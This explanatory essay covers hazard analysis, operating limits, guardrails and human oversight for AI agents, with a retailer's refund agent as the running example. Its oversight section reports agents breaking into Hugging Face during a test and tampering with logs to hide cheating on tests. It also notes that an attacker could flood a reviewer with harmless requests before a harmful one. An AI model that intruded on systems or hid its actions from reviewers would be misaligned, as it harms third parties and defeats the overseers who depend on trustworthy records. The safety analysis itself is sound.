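A company can limit the work by starting with a single threat. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends that AI companies assign one or two people to this. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks, and later analyses could reuse parts of the first one. Few retailers employ such a person, so the refund agent's developer may be better able to do the first analysis and share it with customers. Each customer would then have to correct the control structure to match its own staff, records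 and permissions.

### A study of AI companies' coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents that an AI company uses internally. They focused on loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modeled a generic company using public documents, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumed it already had monitoring, code review and restricted access. They then looked for dangers that remained despite these safeguards.

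They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine the company's control plan as the documents describe it. For each control action, they asked who carries it out, what it acts on and what feedback that person or program receives. This produced a table of 21 control relationships and about 50 places where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in detail but contain much less about who decides the policies behind them.

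Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for imminent threats, 24 hours

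The companies may well have people who do these things. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the finding covers only what an outsider can verify. It is still useful to anyone who buys from an AI company. For example, a retailer that relies on its model provider to pause a faulty model would want to know who can order the pause.

They also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit but nobody who can reduce it. This is less convincing, because their own table gives the executive in charge of safety the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, the documents don't name anyone with authority to pull back a model already in use.

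In the STPA part, the controllers were a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent, and they ultimately controlled the company's code. One unsafe control action highlighted in the analysis is the safety team shutting down an agent too late. The command is correct, but it has no useful effect because the agent has already produced harmful output. The delay could happen because the warning sat in a queue, or because the team saw the problem but had to wait for approval.

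The published figures make a late shutdown plausible. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute delay before review at OpenAI and tasks lasting hours or a day at Anthropic. Both companies monitored sessions after they ended, so an agent could finish a long task before anyone examined what it had done. The figures come from different companies and from documents published by spring 2026, and the study does not show that a late shutdown has caused harm at either company.

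The same reasoning applies to refunds. If 1,000 requests arrive evenly over 24 hours, about 21 arrive in any half-hour. A fault that pays $200 on each request would cost about $4,200 before a manager with a 30-minute delay could react, and $200,000 before a manager who reads the log once a day could. Both managers have the same control action, suspending the agent, so a checklist that covers only whether they can take it would not show this difference.

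Finally, the researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to ask how a sound system could deteriorate through ordinary work. They modelled six activities, such as writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and looked at how small variations in one would affect the others. They describe four patterns:

- Exceptions accumulate and alerts get switched off, so that several safeguards weaken together.
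- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation.

A retailer could face the second pattern whenever its developer changes models. The fourth could affect staff who approve refunds above $200 after reading the agent's summary of a claim. But the FRAM analysis is the least reliable part of the study, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work and the researchers had only documents. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently.

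The study shows that outsiders can apply these methods to AI agents and produce specific questions to ask a company. It cannot be used to estimate how likely any of the hazards are, and the researchers deliberately did not rank them. It also does not show that STPA works better than a fault tree or HAZOP, because the researchers ruled those methods out without trying them.

### What developers do in practice

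Many agent developers have no established method. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, who had all dealt with an agent's risks. Nine said the field was too new for established guidance and relied on their own judgement. Ten had trouble assessing risks, for example because they lacked realistic test cases or could not say what a correct answer would be. Bow-tie diagrams were part of the interview, so their use there doesn't show that the developers normally used them.

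Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks, either because another team had built the component or because they thought the risk was outside their job. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority. An STPA would have included the tool and its owners in the control structure, but getting the weakness fixed would still have required a manager with authority over both teams.

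Developers also prioritized risks to the product's performance, its adoption or the business over wider harms. This would be a problem for the recipient of the wish-list gift, who is neither the developer's customer nor the retailer's. Listing losses for everyone affected before discussing features gives someone a reason to mention her.

All of this evidence comes from one company, IBM, and the counts are of people who raised a subject in conversation. The participants may also be more aware of risk than most, since Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on it. Companies without IBM's ethics board and governance tools could easily be doing less about risk.

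### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can reduce the work considerably. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The analysis identified 20 groups with an interest in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the researchers merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some were useful to know about and easy to overlook, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

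Fifty hazards is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas suggest for a first list. Some entries also break Leveson and Thomas's rules. One is the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a state that leads to a loss. Hong, Timperley and Kästner demonstrated the approach but did not measure how many of the hazards were real or how many the model missed. They expect people to judge which suggestions matter.

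*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from the car industry, based on 3,000 cases of unintended drive force that safety engineers had analysed. Nine language models received the driving situation and had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and how easily someone could control the situation. Together, these three ratings determine the official risk class.

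The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did badly at assigning the risk class. The best model scored 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect answers. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they wrongly classed as needing no special safety measures, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

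Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible accounts of hazards but rate the hazards poorly. Their results suggest caution about the accounts too. The models' descriptions of how each hazardous event unfolds scored at most 0.2 out of 1 when compared with the engineers' versions, so a description can read well and still leave out the circumstances that made the situation dangerous. Today's strongest models are newer and may do better, and the test covers only one malfunction in cars. Refund agents have no official risk classes, so a retailer would find it even harder to tell whether a model's ratings were right.

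The analysis tool can itself be a source of hazards. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses language models to perform STPA, then applied STPA to the tool. They found hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight principles for running such tools, in addition to 21 for the analyses they produce.

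They then had models analyse the tool's design to see which principles would reappear. A pair of stronger models recovered 18 of the 21 and all eight of the others, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. This suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, but the test is generous because the models had the principles in their instructions and a program counted a principle as recovered when it found matching words in the text. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

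Language models may skip cases without reporting it, so the tool creates an empty space for every combination of controller, control action and way of going wrong. The model has to fill each space or explain why it does not apply. This produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system tested. The method guarantees that the model considers every combination, but only within the control structure it has. If nobody has told the tool that staff also refund orders by phone, the completed table will not include the double payment.

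## Operating limits: what an agent may do, and where

A hazard analysis applies only to the system the analyst described. If the retailer later lets its refund agent issue gift cards, the analysis doesn't cover the hazards of gift cards. Makers of self-driving cars address this problem by writing an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself, such as road type, weather and speed. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow.

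Khlaaf proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks in the abstract, so a company would assess it separately for each application. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf describes a domain by the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which data enter and leave, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. These categories help an assessor think of risks, but most are too broad for software to enforce.

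### Limits that something can detect

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles narrowed the operating domain of a fleet already in service by barring Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Three of the taxis had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The taxis may still use surface streets, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

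The danger came from construction zones and police operations, which also occur on city streets, so the freeway ban matches the hazard only roughly. But Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software sometimes failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, and a rule against entering such zones would have relied on that same software. The freeway ban is enforceable because any map shows which roads are freeways.

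Limits on an agent are a compromise between what its deployer wants and what a system can check. A retailer wants its agent never to pay a dishonest claim, but it may have to settle for a limit that a payment service can check, such as "never pay more than $200."

### Limits for the refund agent

For an agent that works only with software, the equivalents of roads are tools and data sources, and the equivalents of speed limits are caps on amounts. The equivalent of weather is any condition that changes while the agent works, such as whether the delivery company's server is responding. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) add two dimensions to the physical ones, namely who has authorised what and social norms such as privacy. Inside the domain, they would also vary the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted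 tools and how long it may work before a checkpoint. This is a position paper, and its example is a robot that checks on people in their rooms, but the scheme transfers easily to software.

The retailer's limits might look like this:

| Kind of limit | What the refund agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Handle refunds on the retailer's own orders; no gift cards, discounts or account changes | The agent has no tools for anything else |
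| Data | See the price and delivery status of the customer's own orders, without delivery addresses | Lookup tools |
| Tools | Look up an order, look up a delivery, pay a refund, send an email | Credentials |
| Amounts | Pay up to $200 and never more than the customer paid; one payment per request, 1,000 a day | Payment tool |
| Counterparties | Send money only to the card that paid for the order, and email only to the address on the account | Payment and email tools |
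| Reversibility | Add entries to a record, but never overwrite or delete them | Database permissions |
| Conditions | Pay only while the delivery server is answering and the list of phone refunds is up to date | Payment tool, which otherwise passes the claim to staff |

All of these limits work whatever the model outputs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends this approach and suggests extra monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable. For the limit in the last row, someone also needs to receive the claims, because valid ones would go unanswered if the agent merely stopped. A payment within the limits can still be wrong, since a false claim can meet all of them.

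### Whether an action can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The last column applies the classes to the retailer.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading an order |
| R1 | The agent's account can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note after saving the old version |
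| R2 | A known further action makes up for it at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Paying a refund, which the retailer can recover only if the customer or a bank cooperates |
| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | Emailing a gift recipient's address to the buyer |

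On this reading, staff would have to approve every refund, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. But a mistaken $60 payment loses the retailer at most $60, even if no one can reverse it, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity. With the $200 limit, the retailer accepts small losses that it may never recover. It can't cap the harm from a leaked address in the same way, so it has to prevent that leak altogether.

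The suggested policy would also produce many approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs from existing agent tests, their program would have asked for approval 1,904 times. At that rate, the retailer's staff would get nearly 1,600 requests a day, probably too many to review carefully.

An undo command can reverse an agent's action only if someone recorded the whole earlier state, the agent's account has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring the earlier state can also destroy work done since. A retailer that restored last night's customer database to fix this morning's errors would lose the morning's orders. In the researchers' file experiments, another person had made a later edit in eight cases, and restoring a saved copy erased that edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when it was in a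 different paragraph, and the program left the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line.

Rolling back the agent itself is easier but achieves less. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the world. If the retailer cuts the context back to just before a payment, the money is still gone, and the agent may pay again.

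People can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft labels for real tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with only 75. Sufi's rating was stricter on 67 of the other 73. An operator would do better to test recovery on its own systems than to trust a label.

### How a calendar agent leaked an appointment

Limits on individual tools cannot prevent every leak, because an agent may cause harm by using two permitted tools in succession. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. Its three tools let it list all events with their details, change an event, and send an email.

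A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" to their calendar for noon the next day, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly. The agent had to read the calendar to find the conflict, and it included what it read in the email.

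Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to derive requirements. They listed the people affected, asked what each of them values, and turned those values into losses. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt news, which led to two requirements:

- Notification emails contain only essential details, and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
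- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

A program cannot check either requirement as it stands, since it has no definition of "private" or "promptly". The formal versions avoid both words' ambiguity:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. The user may confirm these privacy labels. Every email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
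- Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

The privacy rule controls where information may flow, and the notification rule controls the order of tool calls. A program can enforce the privacy rule on a medical appointment by checking whether Bob is attending, without determining whether the appointment is sensitive. The rule therefore also withholds harmless details of events he is not attending, and it would not withhold a private remark in the description of his own meeting.

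The researchers then assigned cases to their four tiers. The software blocks private data from reaching an email and requires a notification after each change. It allows the first notification to each attendee without asking the user, but the user must confirm any email that would include private information. A more cautious developer could block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. That rule might clash with the required notifications, because the agent must list events to find a conflict and then send an email.

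Doshi and colleagues built a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic, to check whether a set of rules works together. Alloy's analyser examines every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. It found no violations once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

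This shows that the rules can block the leak without making the agent useless, at least in theory. The researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept an agent's real tool calls. The result also covers only sequences up to the chosen length and assumes that the data are labelled correctly. Under the Model Context Protocol, such labels are few and optional, so the researchers want to require tool suppliers to declare what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. In the wish-list case, a similar rule would protect the gift recipient only if the order record marked her address as private.

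### How many rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested simpler rules on working agents. They use the term "symbolic guardrail" for a rule enforced by ordinary program code rather than by a second language model that judges whether an action looks safe. For example, an airline's cancellation tool can check that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The other kinds they considered were fixed output formats, rules on the order of calls, rules on data flows, mandatory user confirmations and prewritten replies.

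They applied these to three simulated jobs. The last two columns are for GPT-5.

| Job | Requirements that code could enforce | Runs that broke such a requirement without guardrails | Tasks completed without and with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

Code could enforce 93 of the requirements (74%), and simple checks were enough for 88 of them. The other five, all medical, needed rules on data flows or the order of calls, the two methods in the calendar study. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, the share of runs with violations rose to 62%.

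The agents committed no violations with guardrails, but this was guaranteed because the experiment counted only violations that the guardrails block. The more informative result is that the agents did not become less useful. The gains in usefulness were statistically significant for the car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the error message explains what was wrong, so the agent can try something else. The tests were small, with 50 to 300 tasks each, and language models wrote the medical requirements.

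The remaining quarter of the requirements concerned tone, invented information, set procedures and common sense. One barred the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, which code cannot easily detect. A developer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but many customers would use another word. The refund agent's payment tool can confirm that a customer attached a photograph, but not that the photograph shows a cracked kettle. The retailer most needs to know whether the claim is true, and still has to rely on the model's judgement for that.

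Blocking actions because they are hard to reverse reduces an agent's usefulness more than enforcing a company's own rules does. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. The gate scores each step of the undo from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if any step scores below 0.8. In simulated airline service, average task scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models. In retail, they fell for five of the six, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.46 to 0.21. A likely reason for the retail declines is that the gate also blocks actions customers are entitled to, though the scores do not measure how much harm it prevented.

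### Risk tiers and averages

A company with dozens of agents may not have time to write detailed rules for each one, so it might first sort them by risk. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve properties, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, sensitivity of data and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. The result is one of three tiers. The lowest calls for documentation and logs, the middle one adds measures such as an off switch, and the highest calls for outside validation and perhaps the board's approval. (Singapore's government technology agency has a different ARC, the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. It links specific risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities.)

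Liu and colleagues' example of a physical agent, a category that includes self-driving cars and surgical robots, scores 3 on autonomy, authority to act, blast radius and reversibility. It scores 2 on three other properties and 1 on the remaining five, for an average of 1.92. Their example of an office agent that calls outside services averages 2.08. Ranking agents by average score would therefore place a surgical robot below a program that queries databases in risk, because the robot's low scores on properties such as data access would offset its ability to injure someone permanently.

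The framework avoids this by placing any agent with a single 3 in the highest tier. The average never affects the tier, because the lowest tier requires a 1 on every property, which already excludes any agent averaging 1.5 or more. The tier depends on the highest score and a separate rating of autonomy. This protects against hidden dangers but doesn't separate agents very well. Of the seven examples, four are in the highest tier and three are in the middle, medium-risk tier, including an assistant that only answers questions from documents.

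The method also depends on accurate scores. The scoring guide assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. But the example transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 for authority and a 1 for reversibility, which puts it in the middle tier. The refund agent would therefore be high risk under the guide and medium risk under the example. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that different users may reach different results, but a retailer that wanted fewer controls could follow the example instead of the guide.

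Sorting actions rather than whole agents allows more precise limits. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by the harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

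Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful because an intruder who obtained a new password could read files before anyone noticed. Waghmare and Sufi instead put credential changes in R3. The account comes from the company and includes no error rates. The same approach would still let the retailer automate refunds for late parcels, for example, while staff handled every claim that contradicted the delivery record.

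### Agents without a describable domain

All of this assumes that someone can say what the agent is for. A general-purpose agent has no obvious list of tasks, amounts or counterparties, and Khlaaf's argument implies that nobody can properly assess it as a whole.

Operators do not have to make all of a model's abilities available, however. The model behind the refund agent may be able to write software or plan a holiday, but the agent has only four tools. Many companies limit their agents in similar ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 16 of 20 case studies used workflows that people had laid out in advance, and that 68% of the deployed agents in a survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found that companies' levels of use in production differed according to whether they could limit an agent's information and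 outputs well enough, not whether they had capable agents. Agents have improved since these studies, so companies may now allow longer runs, but the studies show that narrow deployment is practical.

Limiting a retailer's refund agent to listed problems and fixed steps makes it less useful. A customer who received somebody else's parcel along with her own may have to wait for staff because nobody listed that problem. Fixed steps also remove some of the flexibility that makes a language model worth using. If the retailer restricts the agent enough, a conventional refund program would do the job more cheaply and predictably.

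An operator that cannot list an agent's tasks can still limit what the agent's actions affect. IMDA suggests running risky work such as code execution in a closed environment with little access to networks or data. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with broad abilities, IMDA advises companies to use several narrow agents instead of one with unrestricted access. Replit applies a similar limit by separating development from live data. But an agent without access to live systems cannot pay a refund, and code it writes in isolation can still do harm once somebody installs it.

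## Human oversight as a safeguard

The retailer may want people to catch the mistakes that its operating limits let through. Companies often call this keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers several quite different arrangements.

### Approval, supervision and review

A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise the agent while it works, or review its actions afterwards.

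| Form | In the refund example | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A member of staff reads each claim and releases the payment | Any faulty payment the person notices | It is slow, and people stop reading carefully |
| Supervision with power to stop | A manager watches the payments and can suspend the agent | The rest of a run of faulty payments | The first payments have already gone |
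| Review afterwards | Someone checks yesterday's payments each morning | A repeat of the same fault | The money or data may be beyond recovery |

The retailer can combine them. Its staff already approve refunds above $200, and someone could also review a sample of the smaller ones.

None of these prevents harm unless the person has time, information, competence and authority. Staff need enough time to examine a claim before the money goes out. They need to see the customer's photograph and the delivery record for themselves, because an agent that has misread a claim will also summarise it wrongly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the human must be able to "independently see into the loop". Staff also have to know what a valid claim looks like and be allowed to refuse one. If a manager spots a fault at 2 a.m. but needs the software firm's permission to suspend the agent,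 the payments will continue until the firm gives it.

### What oversight is worth

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a formula for the expected loss from each decision:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure, such as a wrong refund decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure becomes harm when the system runs at automation level A. E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm, measured here in dollars.

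If a harmless decision causes no loss, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If harm can come only from a failure, the probability of harm is P(F) times P(H | F, A). Srivastava and Sah also assume that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails.

Here is the calculation for the refund agent, with invented inputs:

| | Without review | With review |
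|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty decisions (1%) | 10 | 10 |
| Share of faults that reach customers | 90% | 30% |
| Harmful decisions | 9 | 3 |
| Average harm | $80 | $80 |
| Expected loss a day | $720 | $240 |

Review saves $480 a day, before the cost of the reviewers. If each claim takes one minute to check, 1,000 claims take nearly 17 hours, so the retailer breaks even only if its staff cost less than about $29 an hour. In Srivastava and Sah's own example, a lender that uses AI to assess credit applications spends $100,000 a month on review and prevents $1.05 million in losses, because each harmful decision costs an average of $50,000. Their inputs are invented too, but the comparison suggests that human review is easiest to justify where single mistakes are expensive.

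The retailer could also reach $240 a day without reviewers by cutting the agent's error rate to a third of 1%. Srivastava and Sah think companies spend too much on making models accurate and too little on stopping failures from doing harm, but they have no data to support this. Their main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They estimate that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. They also infer a 98% chance of failure from this disaster, but a single case cannot show how often such installations fail.

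Srivastava and Sah define a system's automation level as the highest of three scores, each from 0 to 1. The score for decision authority is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two scores measure how hard the system is to override and how slowly people detect failures. A system with a human approver can therefore still count as highly automated if the approver is slow to notice failures.

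The formula leaves out some of the retailer's losses. The wish-list leak involved no failure, so the formula counts it as zero unless the analyst defines failure more broadly. An average also doesn't show the rare day when one fault affects every request. The error rate may also rise if the developer tests less because it expects staff to catch mistakes.

### How carefully people approve

The refund calculation assumes that reviewers catch two-thirds of the faults that would otherwise reach customers. Real reviewers may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after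 50 or more prompts. If the retailer's staff caught faults at the 13.6% rate, review would reduce the daily loss only from $720 to $622. At the 5% rate, the loss would be $684.

This decline is known as approval fatigue. People who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving, especially if they also have their own work to do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it, can have the same result even when the person isn't tired. Staff may see "claim verified" and give less weight to a photograph that shows no crack.

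Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was replacing most approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions as the agent worked let through 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. But each participant faced seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The refund agent's faults are also rare, at one in 100 decisions, so the retailer should probably expect results closer to Anthropic's.

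The same study tested whether people could protect themselves by writing permission rules in advance. In an initial sample of 94 participants, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval did, though the group that wrote rules had only 16 people. Rules can still work well, but this result is a reason to base them on a hazard analysis rather than have each employee write their own.

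Many users let agents act without approving each action. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

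Anthropic interpreted the increase as growing trust. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which suggests that some of them have moved from approving actions to supervising the agent. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The usage figures don't show whether users have good reasons to trust the agent or are just tired of approving its actions.

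Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Because the study covers only reported failures, it can't show how often approval works.

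Improving what people are asked to approve may help more than asking them more often. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The high approval rate is partly expected, since most individual commands are harmless. A plan also gives people something they can judge, because it describes what the agent is trying to achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step.

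Asking a human reviewer about fewer actions can make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard program that sends actions to a reviewer whose attention is limited and who tires as the number grows. Past a certain point, sending more actions makes the outcome worse because the reviewer misses so much. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but it agrees with the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Attackers could exploit the same weakness by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

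### Supervision and review at scale

Supervision avoids constant prompts, but someone still has to follow what the agent is doing. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). METR published his written evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

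The Senate hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's statement that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need more than 580 hours, or over 14 working weeks, to read all the messages and files.

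The refund agent produces far less. One person could look at all 1,000 payments in a day, but only briefly at each, so the retailer's problem is less the number of payments than how carefully someone can check them. If it bought a few dozen agents and ran them around the clock, it would soon face the problem Painter described.

Automated monitoring still needs people to handle its alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false alarms. Monitoring can therefore replace approval fatigue with alert fatigue. They also mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Stopping the agent then prevented further exposure but could not undo what had already occurred.

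Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards allows the most time, and the reviewer can check a sample. Sampling is good at detecting widespread faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a manager examines 50 of the day's 1,000 refunds at random and recognises every fault in them. If ten of the 1,000 are faulty, the manager has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one. If a broken lookup has spoiled 200, the manager will almost certainly find several.

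Reviewers also need records they can trust. Srikumar and Nguyen note that complete logs are expensive to keep and that several companies often hold the data. According to Painter, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with logs to hide how they had cheated on their tests. The retailer should at least compare the agent's records with statements from the payment service, which the agent cannot edit.

### The moral crumple zone

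When oversight fails, the overseer often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators inferred from another reading that there was plenty, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

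The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had better information but little practice at using it. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One pulled the nose up, but recovering from the stall required pushing it down. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators identified several causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

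Elish objects that the operators were blamed much more than the designers, managers and regulators who shaped their choices, but she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. An operator and a company can both be at fault, and the failure of one doesn't excuse the other. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. *What's my role?* (2024) finds that Uber hadn't monitored the driver's alertness because it underestimated how far people relax when they trust a machine. It also concludes that the driver was blameworthy for not watching the road.

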